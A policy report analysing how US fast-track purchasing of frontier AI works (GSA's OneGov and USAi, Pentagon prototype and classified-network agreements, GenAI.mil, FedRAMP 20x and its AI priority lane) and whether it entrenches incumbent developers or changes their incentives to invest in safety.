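# Fast-track government purchasing of AI: effects on competition between frontier developers and on their safety incentives

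## What is fast-track buying of AI, and which ordinary rules does it shorten?

Fast-track purchasing is government buying that shortens or skips ordinary procurement steps such as open bidding, price analysis or full security review. Governments use it in emergencies, and the US military has relied on versions of it for decades to develop new technology. Since 2025 the United States has also used it to buy frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which only a handful of companies (the frontier providers) develop and sell. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed agreements with four AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. In August the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared purchasing for federal agencies, reported government-wide agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Both sets of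 deals appear in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for Congress.

The deals raise an old question about whether quick public purchases narrow the government's choices later, and a newer one about whether government demand changes how carefully companies build AI. Both are hard to understand without some idea of how the slower, ordinary buying process works.

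### An ordinary purchase

In an ordinary purchase, officials describe what the agency needs, research the market, plan the purchase and publish a solicitation, which sets out the requirement, the contract terms and the factors for judging offers. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most federal contracts, governs each of these steps.

The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 requires "full and open competition", which means that every responsible supplier may bid. A responsible supplier is one with the money, skills, capacity and track record to do the job. The Congressional Research Service's *Noncompetitive Federal Contract Awards* (2026) describes the Act's seven exceptions: only one suitable source, unusual urgency, the upkeep of an essential industrial or research capability, an international agreement, another statute, secrecy for national security, and the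 public interest. An official who uses an exception generally has to justify it in writing. For Pentagon contracts above $150 million, the justification goes to the department's senior procurement executive.

Agencies use these exceptions often. Of roughly $793 billion in contract obligations (money the government has legally committed to pay) in fiscal year 2025, about 35% went to contracts that agencies awarded without full and open competition, and the share has stayed between 31% and 38% since 2015. The remaining 65% is a residual that includes every contract with no exception on record. Universal open bidding is therefore the wrong baseline for comparison with fast-track AI deals.

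Officials next evaluate the offers on technical merit and price, and may negotiate. They must conclude that the price is fair and reasonable. Suppliers of commercial products, a category that often covers AI, generally don't have to provide certified cost data, so officials usually judge those prices without it.

After the award, a losing bidder can protest to the agency, to GAO or to the US Court of Federal Claims. A protest to the agency or to GAO generally freezes the contract until the protest is decided, but the court rarely grants a freeze. GAO's rulings don't bind agencies, but agencies usually follow them. The Congressional Research Service describes a case in which the Labor Department wanted to keep the existing operator of a job-training centre in Kentucky. The department published a notice giving other companies eight days to show that they could do the work, but signed with the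 incumbent the next day. A rival protested, and GAO upheld the protest because the department could not have considered the rival's response before receiving it.

After signing a contract, an agency still needs a security authorisation before it can load its data into the product. Cloud services, including AI models that a company hosts, need one approval for the service itself and another from the office that wants to use it. FedRAMP, the civilian government's programme, sets the baseline for the service. The Pentagon builds on it with Impact Levels, which grade a service by the sensitivity of the data it may hold. The Defense Information Systems Agency's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) defines four levels. Level 2 covers unclassified information that needs no special control, Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, Level 5 adds unclassified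 national security systems, and Level 6 covers classified information up to Secret.

These levels measure how much harm would follow if data leaked, changed or became unavailable, not whether a model deceives its users or helps someone build a weapon. April 2025 guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, encourages agencies to test AI products before awarding a contract but does not require it. Ordinary procurement was never much of a check on AI safety as safety researchers use the term, so shortening it removes less of that check than one might fear. If fast buying changes how much developers spend on safety, it probably does so by changing what wins sales.

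The ordinary rules are also changing. An April 2025 executive order told officials to cut the FAR back to provisions required by statute or needed for sound procurement. Agencies adopted the new text through temporary deviations, and formal rulemaking began on June 23, 2026 with proposed rules for 20 parts of the regulation, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR and DFARS Overhaul*. OMB (2026) announced that two more packages would follow. The competition requirement is set by statute, so officials cannot repeal it through rulemaking, but they can change much of the procedure around it.

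### Where the shortcuts act

Preferences shorten the competition step by settling which suppliers are eligible before an agency has a particular need. The main vehicle is GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of preapproved suppliers with prices and terms that GSA has already negotiated. An agency places an order from the catalogue instead of running its own open bidding, and the rules count that order as full and open competition. Suppliers outside the catalogue must be approved before they can receive these orders. A schedule contract typically runs for five years with three five-year extensions, or twenty years in all. White House orders in 2025 pushed more buying into this channel by telling agencies to consolidate purchases in GSA and to prefer commercial products. The rewritten FAR also requires agencies to use certain government-wide contracts unless an exception applies.

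The schedule also shortens the price step, because an agency may rely on GSA's finding that the price is fair. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *Federal Agencies Are at Risk of Overpaying for Products* (2026) sampled 100 frequently bought products and compared the lowest and highest schedule price for each identical item. After the auditors corrected obvious data errors, 71 of the 100 still had a gap of more than 50%. In one contract file, an official had researched 15 of 28,306 products whose prices exceeded the market threshold, and declared all of them fair. The sample included water filters, toner and staples, which many resellers list at once, so the price gaps don't carry over to an AI model with one maker, though the limited checking of prices might.

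After a contract is awarded, its ceiling, the most the government may spend under it, determines how far the purchase can grow before rivals get another chance to bid. Under a multiple-award contract, the suppliers covered by the agreement generally compete for each order, but other companies do not. Purchases below a smaller cap, generally $250,000 when GAO studied Pentagon contracts in 2024, can go through simplified procedures outside the full competition requirement.

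The Pentagon's $200 million AI agreements are other transaction agreements, contracts that fall outside most ordinary procurement rules and that the Pentagon uses mainly for prototypes. The two sides negotiate the terms from scratch. The Pentagon can use one for a prototype if, for example, at least one company that doesn't normally do defence work takes part. The most important feature for competition is that the Pentagon may give the same company the production work without a new competition, if the original award was competitive and the prototype succeeds.

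GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) reports that Pentagon obligations through such agreements rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024. In March 2025 the defence secretary made them the default for the department's software programmes. The audit also shows why an agreement's ceiling should not be read as spending. The Army gave Microsoft a ten-year production agreement for augmented-reality headsets worth up to $21.9 billion, then cut the programme back after technical trouble. From 2021 to 2024, the Pentagon's obligations to Microsoft under all its other transaction agreements totalled $1.7 billion.

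A prototype also does not always lead to a production deal of the same kind. Ten of the 18 weapon programmes that GAO examined planned to return to standard contracts for production, partly because officials wanted to see what the contractor was spending. The Pentagon does not systematically track which standard production contracts grew out of prototypes, so the department-wide pattern is unknown and it is hard to judge whether an early prototype award locks in a winner.

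Accelerated approvals shorten the security step, which determines how soon a product may handle government data. FedRAMP, for instance, now has a fast route for AI. Because approvals are reusable, one quick approval can make it easier to sell to many government customers. Rice (2018) explained in *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide*, a DISA briefing, that a Pentagon approval attaches to a particular service, and that officials who later want that service must build on the existing approval when they make their own decision. A company that is also in the catalogue and has room under its ceiling can take a new order with very little further process, while a rival must first obtain whatever it lacks.

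### The case for speed

Officials at all five agencies in GAO's AI audit said traditional purchasing was badly matched to the pace of AI. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs said a contract under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) can take two years to award, including up to a year for internal approval. Staff on an Army AI project objected to the usual pattern of five years of development followed by maintenance, which suits vehicles better than AI models.

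GAO's *Defense Contracts* (2024) has the best data on delay. It measured the time from solicitation to award for Pentagon contracts above $250,000, but left out the planning before solicitation, so the full wait is longer.

| Route | Median days, solicitation to award |
|---|---|
| Order on an existing contract, 2019–2022 | 21 |
| New stand-alone contract, 2019–2022 | 97 |
| New contract for later orders to draw on, 2019–2022 | 179 |
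| Competed stand-alone contract of $50 million or more, 2022 | 262 |

Stanford researchers estimate that the computing power used to train notable AI models doubles about every five months, which implies more than a threefold increase over 262 days. A buyer who wrote the requirement around last year's models could easily end up buying them when newer ones are available.

That is a strong argument for speed but a weaker one for skipping competition. Most of the time saved in the table comes from already having a contract in place. Across all Pentagon contracts in the 2022 data, the median was 31 days for competed awards and 35 days for awards without competition. Among stand-alone contracts of $50 million or more, skipping competition was faster by 6 to 55 days in three of the four years, and slower by 33 days in 2021. This is not a controlled comparison, because officials choose the route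 for a reason. Still, if competition were the main source of delay, the gap would probably be bigger and steadier.

Fast-track buying can also bring in new suppliers, at least at first. Companies that avoid government work often cite slow awards, intellectual property terms and the need for a special accounting system, and other transaction agreements can spare them much of this.

Buying through an existing contract can reduce an agency's control over the supplier. The Federal Emergency Management Agency needed AI to help local communities plan for disasters, and it used an existing contract because it could not meet its deadlines with a new one. Officials then found that the old terms did not let them require the supplier to test and improve the planning features after award. That testing was more about usefulness than danger, but the terms would also have ruled out a clause about dangerous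 behaviour.

A senior GSA official compared AI to early search engines, telling GAO that agencies should avoid committing to the equivalent of AltaVista just before a Google overtakes it. This is an equally good argument for buying quickly and for avoiding long commitments, because a fast purchase protects an agency from obsolescence only if the agency can also leave the contract quickly.

### Entrenchment and safety incentives

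Entrenchment depends mainly on how quickly a buyer can leave a supplier. An incumbent is a supplier that already serves the buyer when a new purchase is decided. It is entrenched if its advantage lasts even when a rival offers an equal or better product at the same price. In *Promoting Competition in Federal AI Procurement*, a Vanderbilt policy paper from early 2024, Eyre argued that government AI contracts risk strengthening companies that are already dominant, because so few firms control the chips, cloud services and data that AI depends on. Draft White House guidance at the time told agencies not to "improperly entrench incumbents". Eyre was reasoning from the structure of the market before the 2025 deals existed, so the argument is a reason to look for entrenchment but doesn't measure it.

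It would be evidence of entrenchment if agencies kept ordering from the first provider after an equal rival had the same approvals and access, or if they accepted a price rise because retraining staff and rebuilding workflows would cost more. It would be evidence against entrenchment if orders shifted as the ranking of models changed, or if late entrants quickly won a comparable share. A long list of approved suppliers is weak evidence either way, since an agency may buy from only one of them. High sales are also inconclusive, because the first provider may simply have the best model.

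The other question is whether fast-track purchasing rewards or punishes safety investment, meaning the money, staff, computing power and time that a developer spends on making models safe, including delays to release. The worry is that developers will race, shifting effort from safety to speed or capability because a rival might otherwise win. Good evidence of racing would be documents or timing that tie a developer's shortened testing or earlier release to a government award. If a supplier lost business because it kept its safety limits, that would directly show safety being punished, but not how other companies responded. Evidence that fast-track purchasing can improve safety would be a developer adding tests only because a contract required them.

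That last condition is the hard one to meet because private customers, investors and regulators influence the same few companies at the same time as government contracts do. Stated intentions are much easier to find. A memo instructing agencies to avoid lock-in, or a company's promise to put safety first, is evidence of what its writers wanted but not of what the buying did.

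## Which programmes buy frontier AI quickly, and how does each work?

Five US programmes have brought frontier AI into federal agencies since 2025. GSA runs two that any federal agency can use, OneGov and USAi. The Pentagon runs the other three: a set of prototype agreements from the summer of 2025, a chatbot portal called GenAI.mil, and a group of deals from May 2026 for classified networks. The OneGov terms are on a public web page. The Pentagon announced the classified deals without giving prices, contract text or its reasons for choosing the companies.

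Many official pages on these programmes now say "SI" instead of "AI". In September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The Pentagon then renamed the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which had signed the 2025 agreements, the Super Intelligence Office. The order did not change procurement law. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, a DefenseScoop news report, found that the office's website now names only two of its leaders. That makes it harder for outsiders to learn who is choosing the suppliers.

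### OneGov

Agencies have usually negotiated their own software licences, so two departments could pay different prices for the same product. Under OneGov, GSA negotiates for the whole government, and any eligible agency can buy on the resulting terms. The AI deals run through GSA's catalogue, the Multiple Award Schedule. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT joined the catalogue in August 2025 (FedScoop, *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*). That month GSA announced ChatGPT at $1 per agency (GSA, 2025) and offered Anthropic's Claude to all three branches of government for the same price (GSA, 2025).

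In late November 2026, GSA's *Buy SI*, the web page where agencies start, listed five companies: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, which makes an AI search product. Agencies order from the first four through a reseller that already sells to the government. They can order Perplexity's product directly from GSA's online store. The Anthropic and OpenAI offers also cover state, local, territorial and tribal governments, while the others are for federal agencies only.

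GSA has not explained why some companies in its catalogue get a negotiated government-wide deal and a place on the front page. It announced the xAI agreement as a partnership and mentioned no solicitation or rival bids. It also described xAI's Grok as the final frontier model to join its range, so officials seem to have had a fairly fixed idea of which companies belonged there. This does not mean that GSA broke a rule, since orders from the schedule count as competitive.

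An agency that buys through OneGov skips its own price negotiation and most of the search for suppliers. It still has to approve the product's security, although GSA accepts cloud services that are partway through FedRAMP.

GSA's page gives neither an overall ceiling nor a spending total. At the opening prices the fees were trivial, since a thousand agencies paying $1 each would have spent $1,000. The newer Anthropic and OpenAI offers instead discount the price of tokens, the small pieces of text by which developers meter use, so the bill rises with every query. GSA warns agencies that usage costs can grow quickly. OpenAI reports that more than a million government employees have access to ChatGPT and that about 23 million public workers are eligible, but these figures count people who could use the product, not those who do.

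### USAi

USAi is a GSA platform where agencies can test and use several companies' models. It grew out of GSAi, a chatbot that GSA gave its own staff in March 2025, with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, told FedScoop that summer that GSA was talking to other agencies about sharing the tool, partly to help them make better buying decisions. GSA would remain responsible for the infrastructure and analytics.

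GSA now sells USAi to all federal agencies as an "evaluation suite". Each agency pays a fee for the platform, and GSA passes on the cost of the models the agency uses. Model makers therefore sell to agencies through USAi without signing a contract with each one, and agencies can compare models before committing to a large purchase, as GSA's buying guidance recommends.

USAi probably entrenches existing suppliers the least of the five designs. Staff use the models through a shared interface, so they have less to relearn when a better one comes along, and switching should be easier. USAi's weakness is that GSA decides which models appear. Companies that GSA leaves out are not part of the comparison, and its buying page doesn't list the current models or give criteria for adding one.

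### The four prototype agreements of 2025

The Pentagon announced its agreement with OpenAI in June 2025 and those with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. All four are other transaction agreements. Each is worth up to $200 million, and the companies would develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a task in several steps with limited supervision (CDAO, 2025).

Suppliers could apply through Tradewinds, the CDAO's marketplace for AI products. In Tradewinds' *FRONTIER AI STRATEGIC FOCUS AREA*, the office invited applications from companies with general-purpose systems near the cutting edge, as measured by public benchmarks or similar assessments, and planned to make several awards. CDAO slides describe the marketplace as a store of "post-competition, readily-awardable" pitch videos. Companies compete to get their videos into the store, and a Pentagon buyer can then award a contract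 without holding another competition.

The contract data fit that account. HigherGov, a commercial site that republishes federal contract records, lists the agreements with OpenAI (*HQ08832590012*), Anthropic (*HQ08832590014*), Google (*HQ08832590013*) and xAI (*HQ08832590015*) as competed through a "program solicitation". All four records give the number of bidders as "not applicable", so they don't show how many companies lost. They also show significant participation by a "non-traditional" contractor in every agreement, even Google's. That participation satisfies one of the conditions for using this kind of contract.

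xAI's selection drew the most criticism. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) quoted a former Pentagon contracting official who said that the award "came out of nowhere" after the Pentagon had considered other companies for months. Warren, a Democrat, asked whether Elon Musk's earlier role as a special government employee had helped the company. That account and the "competed" label could both be accurate, because an office with an open call can legally take a latecomer. But the label matters a great deal, because follow-on production work can skip bidding only if the first award was competitive. A loose contest at the prototype stage can therefore justify having none later.

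Some critics also thought the Pentagon had cut testing short. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, argued in the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than these four awards did. She also pointed out that the Pentagon had recently halved the staff of its operational testing office. Her objection is stronger against deployment than against the awards, since officials can still test a product bought under a prototype agreement before anyone relies on it. The staff cut is more worrying because it leaves fewer people to do that testing.

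### What a $200 million ceiling is worth

A contract's ceiling can be far higher than the amount the government commits. *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), from the Department of Defense, lists OpenAI's agreement with a ceiling of $200 million, of which the Pentagon obligated $1,999,998, or about 1%, at signing. OpenAI had no right to any further money unless the Pentagon decided to provide it.

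HigherGov's record from March 31, 2026 still shows about $2 million in total obligations for OpenAI's contract, with the end date moved back to June 2027. It lists a potential value of $1,999,999, one dollar more than at the start, and the $200 million appears only in the Pentagon's announcement. Reporters had some reason to expect more when the deal was announced. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) contrasted it with other large Pentagon technology contracts, which often spread a huge headline figure over as much as a decade and guarantee only a small part of it. OpenAI's work was then estimated to finish in July 2026, so the money looked likely to arrive within about a year.

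US Cyber Command committed more money in a much less famous deal, a one-year agreement it signed with OpenAI in October 2025 for training on an AI platform. HigherGov lists the agreement at $3.5 million, all of it obligated.

Breaking Defense calculated that the $200 million ceiling would equal 2% of the $10 billion in annual revenue that OpenAI claimed in 2025. The $2 million that the Pentagon had committed was about 0.02%. A company might still value the announcement as a public sign of trust, which may help with other customers. An OpenAI executive told DefenseScoop that the ceiling reflected the Pentagon's trust in the company. The four ceilings add up to $800 million, but that figure overstates what the Pentagon spent on frontier AI under these agreements in 2025 by a factor of about a hundred.

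The other three companies got the same $1,999,998 at signing, according to the Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), which lists xAI's award under the name AIQ Phase LLC. HigherGov's records for those three date from August 2025, so they don't cover later payments. None of these records cover what the Pentagon pays for models indirectly. The CDAO was already giving military commands access to models through an Army workspace powered by the company Ask Sage, and through larger systems such as Maven, Palantir's targeting and intelligence platform. Money for that use can go to the integrator first and never appear under the model maker's name.

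The unspent 99% still has some value to the company holding the agreement, because officials can use it to order new work within the agreement's scope without inviting other companies to bid.

Google's classified work may be an example of this. A company spokesperson said that its 2026 agreement for classified networks amended an existing contract, according to a Reuters story carried by Rappler. The spokesperson did not say which contract, so it is unclear whether it was the 2025 prototype agreement.

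A successful prototype can also lead to a separate production contract without bidding. In the June 16, 2025 notice that included OpenAI's award, the Pentagon also announced a Navy contract worth up to $96 million with Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm, for wireless networks for civilian mariners. The Navy awarded it without competition, under the exception for work that follows a prototype of this kind, and obligated about $30 million immediately. The contract was for networks rather than AI, so it shows only what the rules allow. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all hold the kind of agreement that makes such a contract possible.

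### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's web portal for commercial chatbots. Officials unveiled it in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It holds sensitive but unclassified data, up to Impact Level 5 on the Pentagon's scale. Google's Gemini was the first chatbot on it, and officials said Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. ChatGPT and Grok arrived on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Claude was never added because the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over limits on military use.

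The suppliers that officials planned to add to the portal were exactly the four companies with 2025 prototype agreements. The initial payments were small, but an agreement seems to have put a company in line to reach a much larger audience. Google was also the only supplier on the portal for almost nine months, during which people learned to use its product.

The Pentagon's own target for giving users the latest AI models is 30 days from public release. It was set in a January 2026 strategy memo, which told officials to work with AI vendors to meet it, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The nine-month wait did not strictly breach the target, which covers new models and not new suppliers, who take longer to bring in. But if the Pentagon can meet the target for companies already on the portal and takes most of a year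 to add another, those companies will look more up to date.

The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a press release of May 1, 2026, reported 1.3 million users and "tens of millions" of prompts in five months. That is roughly 15 to 70 prompts per person, or at most about three a week. Some people surely used it far more, but an average this low suggests that most had not yet rebuilt their work around the tool, so their switching costs may be modest.

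The release also reported hundreds of thousands of agents. Yet in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an official with access to the portal said in September that they could not build agents on it at all. The official also said that the portal had no API, which lets other software call a model, and that 20 minutes with a paid Claude account at home did the work of four hours on government systems. This is one anonymous user's experience, and features may differ between offices, but it is a reason to treat the usage figures as a measure of reach rather than usefulness.

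### Eight companies on classified networks

The May 1 release announced agreements with Google, OpenAI, SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Oracle and Reflection. The agreements cover networks at Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7, a semi-official label for the most highly classified systems. The companies agreed to "lawful operational use" of their products. Anthropic was not on the list, though its Claude model was already running on classified networks inside Maven.

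The announced agreements were at different stages. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported that the first version of the release named seven companies and that Oracle joined a few hours later. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the eight were already on contract and others were still finalising details. OpenAI had reached a classified agreement in late February and described the terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War*. The Pentagon did not say what it would pay, if anything, or when each product would be available.

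It is also unclear how users will get access to the new tools. Washington Technology's *Pentagon makes agreements with 8 companies to add AI to classified networks* reported that they would come through GenAI.mil, but Vincent describes GenAI.mil as an unclassified platform and says that suppliers and deployment methods differ on the classified side.

In coverage of the announcement, Reuters cited unnamed industry participants as saying that approving an AI system for classified networks once took 18 months or more and now takes less than three. PYMNTS, a payments news site, relayed the claim. The Pentagon's release doesn't mention onboarding time. The industry participants may well be right, since companies going through the process would notice a change of that size. But they did not say which approvals they were timing or which companies had gone through in under three months, so the figure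 is at best a rough indication.

The Pentagon said it wanted to avoid depending on a single supplier. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, called it "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner" and said he had wanted open-source developers, makers of proprietary models, and infrastructure firms such as Microsoft and Amazon. Some of the eight companies mainly supply the computers and cloud services on which other companies' models run, so the eight are not all competing to supply frontier models.

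Reflection is the odd one out. It is a startup with backing from NVIDIA, another of the eight, and it had not released a model when the Pentagon announced its agreement. On July 6, 2026 Warren (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask why the Pentagon had chosen it and by what criteria. She also asked whether any official had discussed the award with Donald Trump Jr., the president's son, or with anyone representing him. The question is not evidence that anybody did. Her other questions about selection were broader:

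- How did the Pentagon choose the eight companies, and did it negotiate with others and fail to agree?
- Did all eight get the same contract language, and did any get terms that the Pentagon had refused Anthropic?
- How does the Pentagon decide which model to use for a task, and how does it compare their accuracy?

Warren asked for answers by July 20. The Pentagon does not appear to have published any, though it may have replied privately.

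Reflection's selection has a plausible innocent explanation. Michael called open-source AI a new effort for the department, and officials may have wanted another American supplier early, or tested an unreleased model in private. Admitting a company with no product on the market is also mildly good for competition. But public benchmarks were one of the criteria in the 2025 call for frontier AI, and a company with no released model can't have had any results to show. If the Pentagon used a different standard in 2026, the rivals it left out can't know how to meet it.

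### The programmes compared

| Programme | Suppliers | Instrument | Ceiling | Known spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OneGov | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Perplexity, xAI | Government-wide price agreements, mostly through resellers | None on GSA's buying page | No total on GSA's buying page |
| USAi | Several; its forerunner carried Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Shared GSA platform, with a fee plus usage costs | None on GSA's buying page | No total on GSA's buying page |
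| 2025 prototype agreements | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI | Other transaction agreements | $200 million each | About $2 million each at signing; OpenAI's total was unchanged in March 2026 |
| GenAI.mil | Google from December 2025; OpenAI and xAI from August 2026 | Pentagon portal for commercial models | None in the May 2026 release | None in the May 2026 release |
| May 2026 classified agreements | Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection, SpaceX | Separate agreements, some unfinished at the announcement; Google's amends an older contract | None announced | None announced |

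## What does a fast security approval check, and who gets through it?

Until 2025, getting a security authorisation was often the slowest step in selling cloud software to civilian agencies. The Obama administration created FedRAMP in 2011 so that agencies would stop repeating each other's security reviews. Under its main route, a company first had to find an agency to sponsor it. The company hired an outside assessor to check the product against a long list of written controls. The sponsor reviewed the results and approved the product for its own use, and then FedRAMP's staff did a final review.

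FedRAMP (2025) described itself as "operating in crisis" at the start of fiscal year 2025. The final review alone took more than a year and sometimes nearly two. A new company could expect the whole process to take two to three years, if it could find a sponsor. Nearly 90 services were waiting, and staff planned to finish 50 that year.

Sponsors were scarce because sponsoring takes an agency a lot of work. An industry group complained in 2024 that many agencies struggled to sponsor even one new service a year. It is harder to determine how much companies paid. FedRAMP asked for public comment in January 2026 on a plan for reporting assessment costs, which suggests that it had no reliable figures of its own.

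GSA announced a replacement, FedRAMP 20x, in March 2025. It needs no sponsor, and it replaces much of the written description with "Key Security Indicators", measurable results that a company's own systems can check automatically. For example, instead of describing how it encrypts its traffic, a company might run an automated check that the traffic is encrypted today. After a pilot, FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) opened 20x to all cloud companies, with applications starting in August 2026. The old route closes to new applications in June 2027. Authorisations are now called "certifications", and the old Low, Moderate and High levels correspond to Classes B, C and D, with a new entry level, Class A, below them. Files.com, one of the first companies to reach Class A, did so 23 days after applications opened, according to its announcement, *Files.com Is Now FedRAMP Certified* (2026).

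Most of the early gain in speed came from changes to the old route, not from automation. During fiscal year 2025, FedRAMP cut the final review on that route to under 30 days and approved 131 services that way, compared with 13 through 20x. It moved nearly all its staff onto the backlog. Part of the speed-up also came from narrowing the final review. Staff now check whether agencies have enough information to judge the risk, instead of trying to eliminate the risk themselves.

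### The AI priority lane

On August 18, 2025, FedRAMP began giving priority to AI chatbots that federal workers would use routinely. According to GSA, the CIO Council, which brings together agencies' chief information officers, had urgently requested this six days earlier. GSA acknowledged that the effort would delay FedRAMP's other projects. Companies given priority got extra help before applying and could apply after the ordinary pilot window, which closed on August 18. After approval, FedRAMP and its board would help "to encourage adoption", so the office reviewing a product would also promote it.

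FedRAMP (2025) set five criteria, and a company had to meet all of them:

- The product needs business features such as single sign-on, automatic account management, access based on a user's role, and live usage analytics. This favours companies that already sell to large firms. A lab with a strong model and no business product would have to build all of this first.
- The company must keep customer data separate, and anything a model learns from that data must stay in the customer's environment unless the customer agrees otherwise. Any serious supplier can promise this, so it probably favours nobody.
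- At least five of the 24 major agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act must want the product, or the CIO Council must recommend it. This is the hardest one for a newcomer, because officials are most likely to ask for a product they have already tried.
- The product must be available through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule. GSA had added Anthropic, Google and OpenAI earlier that month, so those three met this condition on the first day. Anyone else had to finish one approval before starting another.
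- The company must be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months of acceptance. This favours firms with modern cloud systems and security engineers to spare. A young company could easily do better here than an old government contractor.

Each of these criteria is defensible by itself. If staff can review only a few products at first, it is reasonable to choose the ones agencies want. But the demand and catalogue criteria also let a company's earlier sales work speed up its approval, which then makes further sales easier.

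### Who has got through

FedRAMP listed ChatGPT first, on September 2, 2025, and OpenAI planned to reach the Low level by early November. FedRAMP dates ChatGPT's first certification to January 9, 2026. A government shutdown took up 43 days of that wait, and the rest lasted about twelve weeks. GSA (2025) announced in November that Perplexity was the second company in the lane. Google was probably the third, since GSA's *AI in Action* (2025) predicted three priority approvals for January and FedRAMP's *Gemini for Government* listing shows one for Google on January 21.

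| Company | Route for its own product | First certified | Level in early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20x, priority lane | January 9, 2026 | Moderate (pilot) |
| Google | 20x, probably priority lane | January 21, 2026 | Low (pilot) |
| Perplexity | 20x, priority lane | February 1, 2026 | Moderate (full) |
| Anthropic | 20x | Not yet | None |
| xAI | Old route, with a sponsor | Not yet | None; seeking High |

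The certification level limits which information an agency can put into a product. Google Cloud tells customers that the Low certification covers publicly releasable information with minimal sensitivity, so an agency needs a higher level for most of its internal work. OpenAI (2026) announced its Moderate approval in April. Perplexity started at Low, according to FedRAMP's *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform* listing. It then became the first company to get a full Moderate certification under the final rules, as Will (2026) reported on November 3 in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*.

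Perplexity's success is limited evidence against the idea that the lane helps only the biggest developers, because Perplexity's platform uses other companies' language models, according to FedScoop. The lane let in a new seller but not a new maker of frontier models. Outside the lane, 20x seems to have helped smaller companies. FedRAMP (2025) announced the first four approvals that July, for Flock Safety, Infusion Points, Meridian Knowledge Solutions and Vanta, none of them a frontier provider. Nearly 100 products had started the process by November 2026, including one from Anthropic.

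Anthropic's wait has not kept Claude out of government, because a model can also run inside a cloud service that already has approval. Anthropic got Claude approved for High-level work on Amazon's cloud platform, and FedScoop's *Palantir, Anthropic, Google deepen ties on government AI use with Claude partnership* described a second way in, through Palantir and Google's cloud. In July 2026 Anthropic was selling its coding and office tools to agencies through a High environment, as it announced in *Bringing Claude Code and Claude Cowork to government* (2026). Having these routes may be why it was in no hurry to get its own certification. They also make Anthropic dependent on its hosts, and Google sells a competing model. If security approvals entrench anyone at the High level, the cloud companies seem more likely to benefit than the model makers.

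A company that wants its own High approval still has to use the old route, because FedRAMP only proposed requirements for a 20x pilot at that level in October 2026. xAI is trying the old route, with the Department of Agriculture as its sponsor. FedScoop's *Grok-maker xAI gets USDA backing in pursuit of FedRAMP High authorization* reported that High approval requires more than 400 controls and cited an accounting firm's estimate that the process could take a couple of years. A FedRAMP marketplace entry that appears to be xAI's has shown the application as in process since April 10, 2026, and it had no authorisations by late November.

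The health department, the Treasury and the government's personnel office were already using Grok to some degree when FedScoop reported on the application. GSA had offered it to every agency in September 2025 with only an "upgrade path" to FedRAMP (GSA, 2025). Google's case was milder. FedScoop reported that when GSA began selling Gemini for Government in August 2025, its individual features already had High approval, but Google was still evaluating compliance for the platform as a whole. Agencies can approve products for their own use, so neither case necessarily broke a rule, and the FedRAMP stage often comes after the sale.

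Outsiders can't easily check whether an early approval leads to more customers. In July 2026, FedRAMP stopped publishing figures on how often approvals are reused. It says agencies use the pilot products widely but admits it lacks the data to show this. ChatGPT's entry lists only one authorisation, but OpenAI says more than a million government employees have access, which suggests the entry is badly incomplete.

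### What the reviewers look at

A FedRAMP review checks whether a company protects its customers' data. The newer rules limit the review to systems that can directly affect customer information. According to FedRAMP, companies in the 20x pilot had to provide a list of the services covered, results from continuous monitoring, plans for fixing known weaknesses, notices of significant changes and incident reports. Officials can use this material to judge who can read the data, how the company has configured its cloud systems and how fast it repairs flaws.

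The check gives the official no information about how the model behaves, how easily someone could misuse it or how long the developer tested it before release. Of the five criteria for the priority lane, only the one on data separation mentions the model, and it concerns where learned information ends up. A developer could stop safety testing entirely and still pass, and would gain nothing from FedRAMP by delaying a release three months to test more. The process does reward spending on security, and some of that work may also make a model harder to steal.

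xAI's application shows how far apart the two kinds of safety can be. A coalition of more than 30 public interest groups asked the White House budget office to bar Grok, citing racist, false and sexually exploitative output. xAI could probably meet all of the 400-odd controls without changing any of that. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings Institution researcher, told FedScoop that approving Grok would undermine public trust in how the government adopts AI. Her worry makes sense if people take the approval as a judgment on the model, which it is not. Agencies can ask for model testing in other ways, including contract clauses, but they have to do it separately.

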